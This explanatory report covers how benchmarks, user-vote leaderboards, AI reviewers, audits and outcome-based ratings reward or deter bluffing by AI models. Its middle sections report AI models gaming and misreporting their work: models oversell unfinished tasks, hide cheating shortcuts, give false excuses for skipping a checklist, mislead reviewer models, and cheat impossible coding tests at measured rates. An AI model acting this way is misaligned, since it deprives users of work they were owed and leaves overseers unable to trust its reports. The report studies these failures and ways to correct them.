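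A benchmark can be strict about errors and still leave an incentive to guess. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work run by Artificial Analysis, a document scores zero if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion in the rubric. This removes the reward for bluffs that the judges detect. But a model that declines the task presumably also scores zero, so the scoring gives it no incentive to decline when it might get a citation wrong.

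Developers have reported how often some of their models decline to answer. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* separated right, wrong and "not attempted" answers, and reported that the company's o1 reasoning models declined more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI published the same three rates for its GPT-5 models in 2025. But Kalai and colleagues observe that people often quote only SimpleQA's accuracy, which its designers did not intend. Independent tests such as AA-Omniscience are more useful for comparing different companies' models, because every model gets the same questions.

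### Objections to penalties

Penalising wrong answers can make a model decline too often. On an earlier version of the AA-Omniscience leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed a model with only a billion parameters as having the lowest hallucination rate, 1 per cent. A model that declines nearly every question will do well on that measure but be of little use. The net score avoids this problem at a penalty of 1, because a model that always declines scores only zero, but higher penalties bring it back. At a penalty of 9, a model that is 85 per cent sure of each answer gets its best expected score by declining every question, even though a user with a trivial question would rather have an answer.

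No single threshold suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. The choice of threshold also affects rankings: on the figures above, Claude Fable 5.1 would lead Gemini 4 Carbon at penalties below about 0.54 points (a threshold of 35 per cent confidence) and trail it at higher ones. Kalai and colleagues answer that the exact value matters less if the question includes it and the benchmark covers several values. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy can do well at all of them.

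This answer works better for benchmarks than for ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be before it answers. A model might learn to abstain only when the prompt states a scoring rule, and to bluff otherwise. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use. Their three categories also fit short factual questions better than long advice, where a model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant.

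Models can also game evaluations that ask for a confidence percentage instead of setting a threshold. Humanity's Last Exam reports *calibration error*, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time can remove the gap by stating 30 per cent confidence in every answer, but users then can't tell which answers to trust. In a more extreme example from Kalai and colleagues, a model invents every answer, states 0 per cent confidence each time and gets a perfect calibration score.

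There are scoring rules under which the best policy is to state one's true confidence, such as the Brier score, which charges the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). But these also depend on the grader. If the grader passes a share f of wrong answers, the confidence that scores best is

p + (1 − p)f

If a grader misses half of the errors, a model that is 60 per cent sure of an answer scores best by claiming to be 80 per cent sure. Training on those scores would then teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

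### Rankings by user vote

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, has no answer key and scores models entirely by users' votes. Willison (2025) remarks in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment now depend on scores like these.

A simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The operators instead use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also underlies the usual reward-model formula. It looks for the set of scores that best explains all the votes at once. On the Arena's scale, which resembles the Elo ratings of chess, the predicted chance that model A beats model B is

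1 / (1 + 10^−((s_A − s_B)/400))

where s_A and s_B are their scores. A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64 per cent of the votes, and a lead of 17 points means 52 per cent.

Bluffing can win more votes than admitting ignorance in such a vote, because "I don't know" has to beat the other model's answer. Suppose the rival is right half of the time, and voters spot each error with probability d. They prefer "I don't know" to a spotted error, prefer any answer they believe to "I don't know", and choose at random between two answers that seem equally good. Abstaining then wins d/2 of the votes, and a wrong answer wins 1/2 − d/4. Abstaining therefore wins more votes only if voters spot more than two-thirds of the errors. In the study of medical advice described at the start, only 42 per cent of lay readers disagreed with the inaccurate answer. Real voters are less consistent than this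 model assumes, and many questions on the site have no single right answer.

Voters also respond to presentation. In 2024 the operators introduced *style control*, which adds variables to the statistical model for the differences between the two answers in length and in use of headings, bold text and lists. If longer answers win more often whichever model wrote them, the calculation attributes that advantage to length rather than to the model. Style control handles features that a program can count, so it does not remove the effect of a confident tone, flattery or an invented quotation. It may also take away some deserved credit when an answer is long because it is thorough.

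### Testing many versions and publishing one

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models and found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on the leaderboard site, then published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

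Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097.

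LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The operators note that the two scores for the identical model lie within each other's margins of error, and that their testing policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to every developer. They also reject a simulation in the paper because its result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions to vary. The paper's summary puts the gain from testing ten versions at about 100 points, though elsewhere the paper puts the gain from 20 versions at about 50. The operators estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. They promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

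The operators seem to be right about luck. The experiment's margins of roughly 20 points correspond to a typical error of about 10, so the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average. This excess is enough to pass several rivals, but it changes the predicted share of votes by only 3 percentage points and disappears with new votes.

Fresh votes do not remove a preference that the voters share. The version that wins is the one voters like best, though LMArena defends the site as a way for developers to find their best model. If two versions are equally accurate, the more flattering one may win however many people vote. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a similar worry about models fitted to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site.

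Access to the votes may make such fitting easier. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with openly available weights received 30 per cent between them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70 per cent, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result does not show that the model would gain as much with human voters. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can get much better at one kind of test without improving much elsewhere.

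In April 2025, Meta's launch announcement advertised an Arena score of 1417 for what it called an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick, which was not the version people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised for human preference, and that Meta's conduct did not match what LMArena expected of developers. It released more than 2,000 of the votes and reported that style and tone had been an important factor. It also added the downloadable version to the site, where that version ranked far lower. The votes were real, but they were for a different model, so more of them would not have corrected buyers' impression of the one they could use.

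## What happens on long projects and research that nobody can fully check?

A grader can compare the short answer to a benchmark question with a key, but a long project produces code, data, charts and a written summary, and the person who ordered it may read little more than the summary.

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which describes his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models. He found that they often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He thinks AI models are improving faster at making their work look good than at the work itself, especially where it is hard to check.

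This is one expert's experience, and he says his tasks are unusual. They are very difficult, many are not ordinary programming, and he often leaves the models running for a long time without supervision. He expects people who work alongside a model on ordinary software to see these problems much less.

### Work that looks finished

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program switch between operations instead of waiting for each to finish. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. It ran no tests of its own, and the existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the conversion, it said it had not.

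Other cases followed the same pattern. A model ran a script to set up new computers, received error messages and reported that the job was done. Another built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions revealed an intermediate answer. It showed Greenblatt a neatly formatted sample without comment, then spotted the flaw as soon as he asked whether there were any issues. The parts that models skipped were usually the harder ones, where nobody could tell at a glance whether the work was complete.

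The models also took shortcuts without disclosing them. Greenblatt had several runs try to raise the same score, then asked a model to merge their approaches and describe how they differed. One approach scored high by blatantly cheating. The merging model did not flag this, so he wasted time tuning a mixture that included it. Cheating was most common when the task was very hard, no program could grade it cleanly, and the shortcut resembled something legitimate. For example, someone building a test attack on a computer system may reasonably simulate some steps at first, but models sometimes presented mostly simulated attacks as complete. On some kinds of tasks with these features, he saw cheating well over half the time.

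A direct question usually got an honest answer, but not always, and asking helps only a user who knows what to ask. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* quotes Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who used Claude to write a paper. He asked for a chart with a band showing three sources of uncertainty. Claude left one out because it seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. Schwartz had asked it to double-check for mistakes, and it had reported none. He concluded that he would have to check every step himself, which most users lack the expertise to do.

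### When AI reviewers believe the write-up

Greenblatt had a second copy of the model review the first one's work. This gave a reasonable picture in simple cases, but the reviewers were surprisingly easy to mislead. Some accepted a misleading write-up even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating it concealed. They did worse when nobody told them what to look for. When the working model wrote the reviewer's instructions, they sometimes specified a much gentler review.

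He also required the model to go through a checklist before it stopped. It gave false reasons for not doing so, such as a lack of time when there was no deadline. He then used a program to keep it working until it reported that it had completed the whole checklist, and sometimes that report was false. He estimates that the prompts and reviews he tailored to each problem solved about 80 per cent of one aspect and 50 per cent of another. The reviewers were ordinary models with reviewing instructions, not critics trained to find errors.

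A reviewer that misses cheating can do more harm when it chooses between several attempts. Suppose one attempt in five cheats convincingly, and the reviewer always prefers a convincing cheat to honest work. If it picks the best of five attempts, the chance that it picks a cheat is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

so cheating rises from 20 to 67 per cent of the accepted work. Greenblatt did notice more cheating when he ran many attempts and kept the best, though he had also been using this method on larger and harder tasks.

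### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt calls the tendency *apparent-success-seeking*, behaviour aimed at seeming to have done a task well, possibly at the expense of other goals. He suspects the cause is a jumble of habits that were rewarded in training, together with something like motivated reasoning. He does not think the models have a coherent plan to deceive anyone.

He guesses that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. In an invented example, a project has a difficult part that the model gets right 40 per cent of the time. The grader adds a point for success and takes one away for a visible failure, so attempting the part earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average. If the grader notices a missing part only 10 per cent of the time, and then takes a point away, leaving it out earns −0.1. Leaving it out and saying so earns −1, because the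 grader then always notices. Training on these scores would teach the model to skip the part without saying so.

The guess fits the behaviour well, but Greenblatt did not have access to Anthropic's training. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of room for more text, and it may have learned in training that running out was risky. This simpler explanation could explain some of the early stopping, but not the missing disclosure.

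### What the critics dispute

In the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* at LessWrong, an employee of an AI company defended the view that current models are "pretty aligned". The employee accepted Greenblatt's observations and now thought the problem was more common than they had previously believed. But they argued that a few years ago many researchers feared models this capable would be *scheming* (covertly working against their overseers to pursue their own goals). Nobody has seen this in ordinary use, they said, and bad habits are easier to detect and measure than strategic deception. Greenblatt agreed with much of this but was less reassured, because he had put the chance of scheming at this level of ability at only about 2 per cent.

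Another dispute is whether the models misrepresent their work or cannot tell that it is bad. A model that names a flaw as soon as someone asks was evidently able to see it. But the question may have prompted the model to check for the flaw for the first time, so the admission does not prove that it knew of the flaw when it wrote its summary. The researcher Wei Dai suggested that honest incompetence may be the more serious danger. People notice overselling even on easy tasks and can press developers to fix it. If a model tries hard and its mistaken solutions look right to both people and the model, asking it for the truth will not reveal the mistakes.

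Another commenter pointed out that employees in large organisations also hide mistakes, since looking competent helps them get promoted, and that changing a model is cheaper than changing an organisation. The point about cost is fair, but a manager can ask a colleague with different habits to check an employee's work, while a second copy of a model is likely to have the same weaknesses as the first.

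It is also unclear how far the account applies to other companies' models. One commenter who had used both Claude and GPT extensively found the problem much worse in Claude, and worse in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4. Greenblatt had heard that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was also less competent at loosely specified tasks.

He made predictions that others can check. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that, within a year, the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45 per cent chance that it would be almost gone. Both predictions concern tasks that will be as hard for the models of April 2027 as his tasks were for Opus 4.6. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work.

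### Tests with impossible tasks

A model's honesty is easiest to measure on a task that it cannot complete, because any claim of success must be false. Anthropic used this method in the *system card* for Claude Opus 4.7, the report on abilities and risks that a developer publishes with a new model. The testers gave several models coding tasks with no honest solution and counted how often each tried to cheat the tests. They then repeated the experiment with an instruction not to cheat. A blog post, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, reproduces the results:

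| Model | Cheating by default | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

The default cheating rate was the same for three versions of Opus, but the newest, Opus 4.7, responded much better to the instruction not to cheat. Every figure is a multiple of 2.5 per cent, which suggests 40 attempts per figure. If so, Opus 4.7 cheated 5 times when told not to, compared with 15 times for Opus 4.6 and 8 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 probably does cheat less than Opus 4.6 under this instruction, but its difference from Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance.

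Bowkis and colleagues cite the 45 per cent for Opus 4.7 alongside OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29 per cent of samples. These figures do not show which model is more honest, because they measure different behaviour. A model can try to cheat a test and then admit it, or falsely claim to have finished a task without having tried to cheat.

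The tests also don't show how often users encounter the problem. If one task in fifty were impossible and models cheated only on those, a rate of 45 per cent would mean cheating on fewer than one task in a hundred overall. However, Bowkis and colleagues observe that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, so it probably also affects tasks that are difficult but possible. The tests support Greenblatt's claim that the models have this tendency, but they cannot confirm how common it is in his kind of work, where nobody knows the right result in advance.

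### The errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues consider what could happen if AI agents did most of the research on whether the next AI model is safe, assuming the agents themselves are not scheming. The research would end in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. Nobody can measure this probability directly, because it would be too dangerous to put the model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judging how much these reveal is itself a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task.

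Training on reviewers' approval presumably favours subtle errors over obvious ones in research, as it does in shorter answers. Similar people who review the work later will tend to miss the same errors.

Suppose agents produce 100 papers, of which 30 contain an obvious error and 10 a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 20 per cent of the subtle ones, so 3 + 8 = 11 flawed papers get through. After training on the reviewers' verdicts, the agents make obvious errors in 5 papers and subtle ones in 15. The number of flawed papers has halved, from 40 to 20, but 0.5 + 12 = 12.5 now get through on average. The reviewers reject far fewer papers than before and may conclude that the research has improved. More flawed papers get through only because training made subtle errors more common. If those had stayed at 10, the number getting through would have fallen to 8.5.

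AI errors may also look unfamiliar. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check the file name. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, and could detect a test from signs that no human reviewer would notice. Such errors may be easy to correct once found. Reviewers can presumably learn to look for known kinds of error, so unfamiliar errors are a bigger problem when the agents change often.

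Agents write faster than people, so reviewers may have to hurry. Some arguments about very capable systems might rely on concepts that people cannot understand. If agents start designing the measures of safety as well as improving the scores, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

This argument is about what could happen. Nobody has yet shown that AI research that has passed human review contains more errors than comparable human research, which also contains undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors in current AI work are relatively easy to catch.

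### Ten papers with one assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound given its assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that before any research the chance that a model is unsafe is 50 per cent. A paper always finds a safe model safe, and wrongly finds an unsafe one safe half of the time. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly clear an unsafe model is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. After ten reassuring papers, the chance that the model is unsafe is therefore

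(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1 per cent

Now suppose that all ten rely on a theory that has a 10 per cent chance of being false, whether or not the model is safe. If it is false, every paper will be reassuring regardless of the truth. The chance that all ten clear an unsafe model becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.101

and the chance that the model is unsafe after ten reassuring papers is 0.101/1.101, or about 9 per cent. An assessor who treated the papers as independent would have understated the risk by a factor of more than 90.

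Adding more papers of the same kind hardly helps. Even a thousand would leave the risk at about 9 per cent, because they cannot test the theory they all assume. Basing five of the ten papers on a different theory would help far more, if that theory also had a 10 per cent chance of being false, independent of the first. The chance that all ten clear an unsafe model would then be (0.1 + 0.9/32)², or 0.016, and the remaining risk would be about 1.6 per cent.

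In practice, nobody knows the 10 per cent, and the hardest connections to allow for are those that nobody has noticed. It is easier to spot that two papers use the same method than that agents share blind spots from the same training, or that reviewers share a bias. Choosing a few key papers would make the connections easier to trace, but if an agent chooses them, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how pieces of evidence depend on each other, as one technique that might help, but such a network can include only the connections that somebody has thought of.

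### Two results on automated research

Two findings from the summer of 2026 seem to point in opposite directions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July by Kirgis and colleagues, tested AI agents on two questions that human researchers had already studied but not yet published on. The agents handled the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. In August, Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had mitigated all ten failures they were given to fix, as judged by measurable goals.

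Part of this contrast is probably due to how easily results can be checked. An agent with a measurable goal can try many changes, look at the score after each and keep what works, all before anybody reads the outcome. An open-ended question has no such score, so the agent must judge which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. Poor judgement here can spoil a project even if all the code runs.

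Ease of checking does not fully explain the difference, because fixing a specified failure is a narrower job than answering an open question and might be easier even if both were equally easy to check. Two projects are also too few to give a success rate. Anthropic was reporting on its own system, and the judges in the other study knew the questions well and may have preferred their own approach. We also can't tell from a rejection whether the agents oversold their work or just did it badly.

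Some of the measured successes could also be reward hacking. Separate tests hidden from the agents would help rule this out.

The rejected papers were in one sense easier to check than most research, because the judges had already worked on the same questions. Bowkis and colleagues recommend checking agents' work this way, against finished research too recent for the agents to have learned about in training. This gives evaluators something close to a known answer where they would otherwise have none. New questions have no such judges, and a less expert reader might have accepted the same papers.

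### Grounds for optimism

Companies have a strong commercial reason to fix overselling because customers want their work finished. Greenblatt expects fairly quick improvement on the kinds of overselling that are easy to notice and measure. In its launch announcement, quoted in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, Anthropic claims that the model finds ways to verify its outputs before reporting back. One commenter on Greenblatt's post said that Opus 4.7 was less inclined to do only part of a job. The same commenter had heard from a supplier of training tasks that Anthropic had introduced rules against some of these behaviours at least a month before the post.

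This pressure weakens when customers cannot tell what went wrong. Customers will complain if a program crashes, but they may not notice that a plausible market analysis is mistaken, and may order another. They might still notice that one model's work is better overall, even if they cannot say why. But a company can satisfy most customers by improving its grading of tasks that are commercially valuable and fairly easy to check. Whether that improvement carries over to other tasks is uncertain.

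Developers' honesty and safety scores for their own models are also improving. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls the model its most aligned to date on an automated test of behaviour. When Anthropic monitored its own use of the model, it found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. In these cases the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing any goal of its own.

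The low figure is reassuring about the behaviour it measures, which does not include overselling. A model can skip half of an analysis without breaking through any restriction. Greenblatt also argues that a fixed set of tests may show progress simply because the tests have become easy, since misbehaviour tends to appear on tasks near the limit of a model's ability and that limit moves with each release. He found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved worse in his work than their system cards had led him to expect, though he attributes part of this to his unusual tasks.

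Errors may still come to light as people use and build on the work. Greenblatt discovered the failed set-up script when he tried to use the computers. A later experiment's failure may likewise expose a false result in AI research. But this works only if somebody can recognise the later failure and survive it. An analyst can revise a bad forecast, but if a mistaken safety assessment leads a developer to release a dangerous model, the harm may occur before anyone corrects the assessment.

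## Can audits, later outcomes and liability make honest advice pay?

An evaluator who cannot check every answer can still check a few thoroughly. If the checks are random and the penalty for a detected error is large enough, bluffing may lose points on average even though most bluffs go unnoticed.

Suppose a model knows that its answer is wrong. The answer earns 1 point if nobody audits it and loses L points if somebody does, while an honest "I don't know" always earns h. If q is the *audit rate*, the share of outputs that receive an expensive, reliable check, the wrong answer earns on average

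(1 − q) − qL

Honesty pays when this is less than h, which means

L > (1 − q − h) / q

With h = 0.3, the penalty must exceed 13 points at an audit rate of 5 per cent, but only 2.5 points at 20 per cent.

This assumes that the evaluator accepts every unaudited wrong answer, that audits catch every error, and that the model cannot tell which answers auditors will check. If auditors miss half of the errors, an audit rate of 5 per cent has the same effect as a rate of 2.5 per cent, and the penalty must exceed 27. If auditors always miss a certain kind of error, no penalty will deter it.

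The minimum penalty also deters only answers that the model knows to be wrong. At L = 13 and a 5 per cent audit rate, a wrong answer earns 0.3 on average, the same as abstaining, so a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining. Some benchmark penalties are meant to make a model abstain whenever it is less than 75 per cent sure. To do that here, L would have to be 55 at an audit rate of 5 per cent and 13 at 20 per cent.

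In 1968 Gary Becker analysed crime as a choice in which offenders weigh the gain against the punishment and the chance of being caught. A state can then save on police by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. In 1979 Robert Townsend studied a lender who must pay for an inspection to learn how a borrower's business is doing. In his basic model, the lender inspects only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay in full, because nobody gains by falsely reporting a success. In the example above, a model has no reason to fake ignorance, so auditors should check its answers rather than its abstentions.

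### Why training is not deterrence

The threat of a fine can make drivers obey a speed limit even if they have never been fined. Some current models also adjust their answers to a scoring rule stated in the question, but a training algorithm updates a model based only on the scores it receives. If nobody audits a certain kind of bluff during training, every example of it earns the full reward.

Rare, large penalties also make the scores noisy. At the minimum penalties above, the score of a bluff has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points when 5 per cent of answers are audited, and 1.4 when 20 per cent are. Estimating the average reward for bluffing with a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 930 bluffs at the 5 per cent rate and 200 at the 20 per cent rate. Those samples require similar numbers of audits, 47 and 39, so the saving on enforcement that Becker described largely disappears.

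Some algorithms even cancel out the size of the penalty. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common one, samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains four bluffs worth 1 point each and four abstentions worth 0.3 each. At an audit rate of 5 per cent, all four bluffs escape audit 81 per cent of the time, and each bluff then scores +1 and each abstention −1. If an audit catches one bluff, the division also shrinks the penalty, so the four bluffs' combined score is at worst about −1.5, however large L is, compared with +4 when none is audited. Training would therefore reinforce bluffing at any penalty.

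Large penalties also magnify the effect of auditors' mistakes. With the penalty of 55 and an audit rate of 5 per cent, if auditors wrongly fail one right answer in ten, the average reward for a right answer falls from 1 to 0.72. The model should then abstain unless it is at least 83 per cent sure, up from 75 per cent.

### Correcting a cheap judge

Instead of setting a penalty by hand, developers can use audits to correct the scores of a cheap judge. The judge scores every answer, and an expert rescores a random share q. Call the expert's score the gold score. The training reward is then

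judge's score + (gold score − judge's score) / q

for an audited answer, and simply the judge's score for the rest. Suppose the judge gives a flattering answer 8 out of 10, the expert would give it 5, and the audit rate is 10 per cent. The answer earns 8 without an audit and 8 − 3/0.1 = −22 with one. Its average reward is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−22) = 5, exactly the expert's score.

The correction adds variance of

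(1 − q)/q × (gold score − judge's score)²

which is 81 here, or a standard deviation of 9 points on a ten-point scale. If the judge had given the answer 5.5, the standard deviation would be only 1.5. A good judge therefore makes audits go further. But training tends to find the answers that the judge overrates most, which are also the ones with the noisiest corrections.

The same correction works for measuring a finished model's accuracy, where noise matters less because the estimate averages over many answers. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 70 per cent, and a judge marks 10,000 of its answers as right or wrong, disagreeing with experts on 10 per cent of them. An estimate from 500 random audits alone has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Adding the judge's corrected scores reduces this to about 1.5 points, which would otherwise take about 1,000 audits. If the judge disagreed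 with experts on 20 per cent of answers, the correction would save almost no audits. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference, and *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) cites several versions designed for evaluating language models.

Researchers have begun to train models this way too. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tests corrections in GRPO on a task called Countdown-Code. It proves that correcting individual scores gives the same update on average as auditing everything, if the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation. The paper also tests a method from Sakib and colleagues that does not need this condition, because it audits whole groups and corrects the scores after the division.

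The paper's own method for spending a limited audit budget used about 28 per cent of the audit labels and stayed within about two points of a full audit on unseen problems in all three runs. The correction based on uniformly random audits fell much further behind. Noise is the likely reason, since this correction gives the same update on average as the full audit, which did well. For example, if the weak check gives a wrong answer a reward of 1 and the paper's target is −0.8, a random audit at a rate of 28 per cent changes the reward to 1 − 1.8/0.28, or about −5.4.

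*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reduces the number of labels needed by auditing only the answers that the automatic check accepts. These answers are either genuine successes or hacks, so the method estimates which changes to the model would raise acceptance and which would produce more hacks, then subtracts the second from the first. If the check accepts 40 per cent of answers and auditors examine a quarter of those, they examine only one answer in ten. The method cannot recover correct answers that the check rejects. A variant removes the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate, so that reducing hacks does not simply make the model pass the check less often. Outside language models, *DeDPO* (2026) uses a related correction to train image generators on cheap, noisy preference labels, and reports that it can replace much of the human labelling.

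These corrections rely on knowing each answer's chance of an audit. According to *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026), reviewers typically concentrate on fluent or high-impact outputs and often leave weaker or ambiguous ones unreviewed. If they check 20 per cent of fluent answers and 5 per cent of clumsy ones, dividing each correction by its audit rate accounts for the difference. But no weighting can reveal the judge's mistakes on a type of answer that reviewers never check. The paper's method instead infers people's likely preferences on unreviewed answers from how similar those answers are to reviewed ones, and the paper reports better agreement with human preferences than the original judge achieved. This inference is only as good as the measure of similarity, which a random audit does not need.

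### Rating advice after its consequences

Evaluators can also rate advice more accurately if they wait to see its outcome. The customer in the simulated television shop praised the chatbot before finding out whether the set had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues proposed a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a second language model simulates what happens after the customer makes a choice, such as whether the television meets the customer's requirement. The evaluator sees this simulated outcome before rating the chatbot.

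The second model simulates the outcome without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by describing the television more favourably. This removes the incentive to mislead the customer even if the simulation is not very accurate, although an inaccurate simulation can still reward bad advice.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each question offered three options with a price and eight features. In each setting, they trained on 10,000 comparisons and tested on 1,200 new cases, using Llama-3.1-70B to simulate both the customer and the outcomes. True quality was measured on a scale where buying nothing counts as 0. In the shopping setting, Llama-2-7B averaged −0.71 after ordinary reinforcement learning on immediate ratings and 0.18 after training on ratings with partial information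 about the outcome. Average satisfaction, rescaled from −1 to 1, fell from 0.97 to 0.41, probably because honest answers disappointed some customers. When the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, true quality still reached 0.12.

A study with 200 people gave similar results. Each participant shopped with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Participants rated the model from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

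| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True quality | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome barely differ, so an evaluator relying on them could not have told the good adviser from the bad one. The benefit also extended somewhat beyond shopping. On TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, a model trained only on the shopping task scored 0.50 for avoiding hallucinations, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

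Shopping is a favourable case because the outcome is simple and the customer soon discovers it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice with consequences over many stages would need a more elaborate simulation. A language model that simulates a patient's next ten years may have the same medical misconceptions as the chatbot, and advice based on them would then be rated highly.

### Real outcomes

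Real outcomes avoid the simulator's errors, but they take time. Liang and colleagues derive how much an evaluator can miss by rating too early. If each period counts γ times as much as the one before, the part still unseen after N periods makes up at most

γ^(N+1)

of the largest possible difference in total value. With γ = 0.9, this is 31 per cent after ten periods and about 1 per cent after forty. With γ = 0.99, it is still 90 per cent after ten. Waiting a short time is therefore enough when early consequences matter most, as with a restaurant, but not for a pension or a diet whose harm appears months later. By the time a pension pays out, the developer will have replaced the model many times.

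Until real outcomes are known, developers could use forecasts. An AI judge predicts the outcome on the day the advice is given, and developers later correct the prediction for users who report what happened. This is the same method as the audit correction, with the real outcome replacing the expert's judgment. But users who report back are not a random sample. People who lost money may complain more often than people who did well, and some of those who suffered most may never answer.

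Even a complete record of outcomes can mislead if different people get different advice. Suppose a chatbot correctly recommends surgery to severely ill patients and rest to mildly ill ones. Sixty per cent of the severely ill recover with surgery, but only 40 per cent would have recovered with rest. Ninety per cent of the mildly ill recover with rest. If the developer rewards each recommendation by its outcome without adjusting for severity, rest will score 90 and surgery 60, and training will push the chatbot to recommend rest to everyone.

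A patient can follow only one recommendation, so the outcomes of two recommendations can't be compared for the same patient. A simulator can supply an outcome for every answer sampled in training, but in the real world we see only the outcome of the advice the patient followed. Randomly varying the advice across patients would show the average difference between surgery and rest, as a clinical trial does. A developer might reasonably randomize recommendations between two suitable televisions, but seldom between treatments for a serious diagnosis outside a proper trial.

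Judging advice by later outcomes also rewards unnecessary treatment, since a car with a needless new engine still runs. The score in the simulated shop could penalise overspending because the researchers knew the price of the cheapest suitable option, but a real customer may not know it.

### Experts who can cheat

Economists test remedies for this problem in small artificial markets. In Alexander Erlei's 2025 study, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, four experts compete for four consumers. Each consumer has either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and does not know which. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves both kinds of problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small kind. Experts set their prices first, then diagnose each customer perfectly and decide what to do. A consumer who stays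 out of the market earns 1.6.

An expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive one for a small problem, or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. The study compares a market without rules with two remedies:

- Under *verifiability*, the consumer can see which treatment the expert gave, so the expert must charge the price of that treatment.
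- Under *liability*, the expert must solve the problem but may still overcharge.
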